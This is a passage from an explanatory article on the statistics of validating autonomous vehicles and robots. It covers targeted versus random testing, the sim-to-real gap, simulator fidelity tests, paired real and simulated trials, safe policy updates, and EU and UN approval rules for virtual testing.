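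$$E[\theta_{targeted}] = q\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

For example, take ten scenario types and a budget of 1,000 runs. Targeted testing makes 100 runs in each type. The fault affects only one type, where it causes a failure in 0.5% of scenarios. The better method depends on how common that type is:

| | Type makes up 1% of traffic | Type makes up 60% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure before testing | 0.005% | 0.3% |
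| Chance that random testing misses the fault | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that targeted testing misses it | 61% | 61% |
| Average remaining after random testing | 0.0048% | 0.015% |
| Average remaining after targeted testing | 0.0030% | 0.18% |

Targeted testing is better when the type is rare, because it gives that type 100 runs, while random testing gives it about ten. When the type is common, random testing is better because it gives the type about 600 runs. The two methods break even when the type makes up 10% of traffic. Choosing the wrong method reduces safety nearly a hundred times as much when the type is common as when it is rare.

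This version of targeted testing spreads its runs over the types but chooses at random within each, and a good search does better. If it raised the chance of revealing the fault from 0.5% to 5% per run, targeted testing would miss the fault only 0.6% of the time and would be the better method in both cases. For a fault that affects all types equally, Zhao and colleagues show that targeted testing is better exactly when each run's chance of revealing the fault is greater than *q*. They conclude that neither method is always better.

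### Many faults, little risk

The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years removes as much risk as fixing a thousand 5,000-year bugs.

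Tools for finding failures are usually designed instead to find varied failures quickly. *SimFusion* (2026), which combines simulators of different accuracy, takes 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 seconds for a method that uses a surrogate model. Its evaluation also measures how varied the failures are. Speed and variety are sensible goals for debugging, but neither shows how often the failures would happen on the road.

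Rare faults can also be so numerous that repairing them one at a time hardly helps. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a very large number of different rare events, a "heavy tail" of surprises, could make it ineffective to drive until the car fails and then fix the fault. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of these events to be highly confident in a car's safety may cost too much, even if the car handles every known hazard.

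### What a repair does to earlier runs

Suppose a car has 50 faults, each of which causes a failure in 0.01% of random scenarios, so θ is 0.5%. In 1,000 random runs, the tester finds about five of them. The developer repairs all five perfectly, and when the tester repeats the same 1,000 scenarios, they all pass.

The zero-failure formula would now give a violation probability below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but the true value is still about 0.45%. The formula fails because the developer changed the software until it passed these particular scenarios, so what was a random sample for the old version is not a fair test of the new one. The repeated runs show only that the repairs worked in those scenarios and didn't break anything else in them. A claim about the repaired car needs new random runs, and conservative Bayesian rules may require more of them than the original test.

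The Good–Turing estimate reflects the remaining risk better if the tester applies it to faults instead of traffic categories. If each of the five faults caused exactly one failure in the original 1,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new fault is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, close to the true 0.45%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five faults, and it requires random runs, perfect repairs and a reliable way to tell whether two failures have the same cause.

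Some old scenarios stop testing what they were meant to test. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes into a gap and gets too close to another vehicle. A later version keeps larger distances, so in the same scenario it never changes lanes, and the run doesn't test whether its lane changes are safe. They therefore recommend generating new test cases for each version.

The catalogue of traffic types stays valid after a software update because it describes the traffic, not the car, so a developer can reuse it to decide where to test the new version. The record of which types the car has passed doesn't automatically carry over, and Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggests that updates may come as often as every week. A coverage figure that combines runs from several versions doesn't describe any of them.

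## From the simulator to the road: what the guarantee covers

When the runs come from a simulator, the guarantee from every rule described so far covers only the simulated system. If the ferry passes 4,603 random simulated encounters, the tester has 99% confidence that the simulated ferry fails in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. The real ferry may drift in a current that the simulator leaves out, or its radar may lose a small boat in heavy rain. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how the system behaves in the simulator and in the world, and no calculation that uses only simulated runs can measure it.

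### Three sources of error

Zhao and colleagues compare two estimates of the violation probability, one from simulated runs and one from real driving. If θₛ and θᵣ are the true values in the simulator and on the road, and hats mark the estimates, the difference splits into three parts:

$$\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r = (\hat\theta_s-\theta_s) + (\theta_s-\theta_r) + (\theta_r-\hat\theta_r)$$

The first part is sampling error in the simulator, which arises because the tester ran only some of the possible scenarios. The second is the simulator's bias, and the third is sampling error on the road. More simulation reduces only the first, which is often the smallest. For a road sample of 500 scenarios with a violation rate of 3.4%, and a simulator with a rate of 2.25%, the typical sampling errors in percentage points are:

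| Simulated runs | Error from the simulated sample | Error from the road sample | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Running 25 times as many simulations reduces the combined error by only 7%. The bias stays the same until somebody changes the simulator.

### A fidelity test with 500 road scenarios

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is accurate enough to estimate risk. The tester chooses a tolerance and a required probability, then calculates the probability that the simulated and real rates differ by no more than the tolerance. In their worked example, the tolerance is 0.02 (two percentage points) and the required probability is 0.95.

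The "failures" in this example are near-misses. The car has 17 in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is −0.0115, with a standard error of about 0.0088. Treating the difference as normally distributed, the probability that it lies within the tolerance is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02+0.0115}{0.0088}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.02+0.0115}{0.0088}\right)\approx 0.83$$

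The simulator fails the test. The procedure then tells the tester to add simulated runs and, if that doesn't help, to improve the simulator. Each attempt uses the same 500 road scenarios:

| Attempt | Simulated near-misses | Simulated rate | Probability of being within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
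| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | 0.95 |

The second attempt got closer mainly because the simulated rate happened to rise. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 0.84, and unlimited runs only to 0.85.

The simulator passed on the third attempt by a single near-miss. With 57 near-misses instead of 58, the probability would have been 0.946 and the simulator would have failed again. If the 4,000 runs include the first 2,000, the second batch from the original simulator contained exactly 57 near-misses. The figures are only an illustration, but they give almost no evidence that the improved simulator is better than the original.

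### Does repeating the test keep the 95%?

A simulator whose true gap is at the two-point limit should pass no more than 5% of the time. But if the true rates are 3.4% on the road and 1.4% in the simulator, an exact calculation gives a 7.5% chance of passing a single attempt. The chance is above 5% because the test relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for such small counts.

Now suppose the developer keeps changing the simulator without reducing the gap, makes 2,000 new runs after each change, and stops at the first pass:

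| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing, same 500 road scenarios | Chance of passing, new road sample each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 54% |

The 95% confidence guarantee no longer holds after retries. Confidence falls less if every retry uses the same road sample, because an inaccurate simulator passes mostly when that sample happens to contain too few near-misses, and running new simulations doesn't change the sample.

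But these figures assume that the changes to the simulator are unrelated to the road results. A real developer would adjust the simulator until it matched those results, which would build any sampling error in the 500 scenarios into it. With enough adjustable settings, a simulator can match almost any sample, so passing the test would not show that it is accurate.

The tester can avoid this by tuning the simulator on one set of road runs and testing it once on another. If the tester plans three attempts in advance, dividing the permitted 5% among them raises the required probability to 0.983, which the improved simulator would not have reached. If the simulator still fails at the end, Zhao and colleagues have the tester report the smallest tolerance at which it would pass. The tester could also have done this straight after the first attempt, which would have given a gap of up to 2.6 percentage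 points at about 95% confidence. I find that figure more useful than a pass after two retries.

### What the certified simulator adds

Zhao and colleagues then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and count 1,415 near-misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simulator's near-miss rate is 2.69% to 2.98%. The rate measured on the road, 3.4%, lies outside that interval.

To turn this into a claim about the road, the tester has to add the two-point tolerance on both sides, which gives a range from 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 5.4%, so the 50,000 simulations add very little to the estimate of the real near-miss rate. Zhao and colleagues state that the tester also needs evidence from outside the sample, such as the quality of the physical models and of the simulator's development. They leave the Bayesian calculation that would combine all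 this evidence to future work.

The simulator in the example was also too optimistic at every attempt. The test treats overestimates and underestimates of risk alike, although missing a real hazard is far more dangerous than flagging a false one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the simulated and real rates can be similar even when the failures are very different. For example, a car might have near-misses at roundabouts in simulation but in rain on real roads.

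### When real failures are too rare to see

Suppose the tester cares about crashes, and the real car crashes in one scenario out of 10,000. About 95% of road samples with 500 scenarios will contain no crash. In those samples, the estimated crash rate and its estimated standard error are both zero. A simulator in which the car cannot crash also gives zero for both, so the formula shows perfect agreement and the simulator passes at any tolerance.

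An exact calculation avoids this absurd result but can't make up for the lack of data. With 500 crash-free scenarios, the zero-failure formula shows only that the crash probability is below 0.6%, which is 60 times the true value. A tolerance of two percentage points would be 200 times the true value.

Near-misses are frequent enough to compare, which is presumably why the worked example uses them. But a simulator that reproduces near-misses accurately can still get crashes wrong, for instance if it models gentle braking well but emergency braking on a wet road badly.

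### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

A tester learns more by simulating each real trial and comparing the two results directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to estimate how well a robot arm performs in reality. In its simplest form, their estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

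Here *Y*ᵢ is the score in real trial *i*, *f*ᵢ is the score in the matching simulation, and the second sum covers *N* further simulations. If the robot averages 0.60 in the real trials, 0.70 in the matching simulations and 0.72 in the further ones, the estimate is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. The first term corrects the simulator's bias, so the simulator doesn't have to pass a fidelity test first.

The robot had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them down in the right place, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Badithela and colleagues tested two control policies on about 120 real objects. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and took more than 2,100 further models from an existing library. With 60 paired trials and a confidence level of 90%, they compared the method with real trials alone:

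| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose policy, three positions | −0.05 | none |

In the first case, 700 further simulations narrowed the confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. More simulations help only up to a point, because the average difference between real and simulated scores is still estimated from 60 pairs. In an experiment with up to 50,000 simulations, the interval barely shrank after about 5,000.

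The last row shows that there is a saving only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores. With three starting positions the robot usually succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the few failures.

The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects that had no real counterpart, such as plates, but the real and simulated objects still came from different sources.

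Simulation can reduce the amount of real testing needed by much more when the simulator closely matches reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) reconstructs recorded drives in a simulator and uses control variates, a related correction, to estimate how close a car comes to other vehicles at intersections. Its 138 paired samples had a correlation of 0.995 and gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples would have. In their simulations, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from a method of this kind can contain the true value less often than stated, and that adding simulations can make this worse.

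Neither method removes the difficulty with rare crashes. Even if 500 real scenarios and their simulations all agree, real and simulated outcomes could still differ in up to 0.6% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The tester therefore can't use either method with these 500 scenarios to show that the real crash rate is below 0.6%, however many more simulations they run.

### Testing each update on the old version's data

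A developer who has a safe version in operation can avoid relying on the simulator's accuracy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method called Dejavu for deciding whether a policy trained in simulation may replace the current one. The candidate must pass a test before it controls the real machine. The test uses only recordings of the current policy to assess how the candidate would have performed in the same environment.

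This is importance sampling again, applied to the machine's own actions. Suppose that in some situation the current policy brakes half the time and the candidate would brake 60% of the time. A recording in which the machine braked gets a weight of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and one in which it didn't gets 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The weighted cost of one run is

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min(\rho_{0:t},\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

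where *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t* (for example, 1 if a robot is above its speed limit), ρ₀:ₜ is the product of the weights so far, ρₘₐₓ is a cap on that product, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count less. The average of *X* over many recordings estimates the candidate's cost. A confidence sequence turns the recordings into an upper bound on that cost. The candidate passes once this bound, plus a small allowance for steps after the cut-off *H*, is within the cost limit.

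The method keeps one guarantee over an unlimited number of updates. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 7.5% chance that any unsafe candidate would ever pass, and a 2.5% chance that the first policy was already unsafe. The method divides the 7.5% among the tests in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate passes, the next test reuses its share. This is valid because passing a safe candidate uses up none of the permitted error, and if an unsafe one passes, the guarantee has already failed.

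The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
- The product of the weights never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody trains or selects a candidate using recordings or test results from the current policy.
- The first policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The recorded runs are independent, and the environment doesn't change.

The third assumption prevents the tuning problem in the fidelity test. The second is harder to satisfy. If the braking choice above came up 100 times in a run, the weights would vary so much that about 50 recordings would give only as much information as one run of the candidate. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise candidates during training for departing from the current policy, so each update has to be small. Recordings also provide no evidence about actions the current policy never takes. If the old ferry software always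 turns to starboard, its recordings can't show what would happen if the new version turned to port.

The experiments covered a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazard zones, and a small grid of ice. In all three, the "real" environment was itself a simulation with different settings, such as stronger actuators, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Each method ran 20 times per task:

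| Method | Safety | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Met its guarantee on all tasks | Best of the safe methods |
| Earlier test on recorded data | Safe | Hardly improved on the first policy |
| Simulation training with a safety penalty, no test | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| Training directly in the "real" environment | Often broke the cost limit | Highest |

Twenty repetitions are few for checking a 90% guarantee. A method that failed 20% of the time would still show two failures or fewer in about one in five such experiments. The cap also removed 20% of the average weight for the running robot, 8% in the hazard task and 2% on the ice. Cutting weights makes a candidate look better than it is, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these experiments.

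Tangri and Calliess say the main limitation is the amount of data. For the running robot, their formula implies that the first test needs at least 425 recordings of 1,000 steps each, even if the candidate incurs no cost. A candidate whose cost is half the limit needs at least 850 on average, out of a maximum of 1,024. The guarantee is just as strong with a poor simulator, but more candidates fail or need a long test.

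### What approval bodies ask of virtual tests

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), leave it to the manufacturer to define the acceptable risk and derive test targets from it. A footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, without a confidence level. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula would require 30 million hours without a death, equivalent to a hundred cars driving continuously for 34 years. At 63% confidence, it would require 10 million hours.

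The regulation requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible. They must document what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its models and code are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. They must also justify the permitted difference between simulated and real results, trace how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs, and add safety margins where necessary. All of this goes into a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests.

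These rules don't specify a number of simulated runs or a confidence level. They resemble the fidelity test of Zhao and colleagues, except that the manufacturer chooses the measure of agreement as well as the tolerance. The rules also require the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios. This condition is demanding, and the regulation gives no statistical method for showing that a manufacturer has met it.

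The regulation is more specific about physical tests. It lists situations that the vehicle must handle and requires, for instance, that a lane-keeping test last at least five minutes. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year and show that the vehicle's record on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. Zhao and colleagues end their procedure with a similar step, in which the tester rechecks the simulator as real data accumulate.

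The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is an amendment that takes a step towards approving cars with automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. The existing scheme for driverless vehicles limits registrations to 1,500 per type each year. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for valet parking. The amendment does not change the rules on simulator credibility.

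The United Nations followed on 24 June 2026, when its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case and operate a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

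According to a United Nations notice (2026), such a regulation, once adopted, takes effect only on the date it specifies, in every participating country that has not objected or announced that it won't apply the rules from that date.

S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must test using credible methods, including simulation and track tests. Like the EU's requirement, this one concerns the quality of the evidence and does not set a stopping rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) records a proposal from the preparatory work for provisions on assessing the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual tests.

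A draft ISO technical specification comes closer to stating an amount of testing. Betschinske and colleagues report that it suggests about as much road driving for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions as for current systems that a driver must supervise. This amount therefore follows existing practice and doesn't correspond to any particular confidence level.

For ships, DNV's researchers propose stopping when the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a goal, but a tester would still need to choose a risk limit, a confidence level and a way to show that the simulator is accurate enough.
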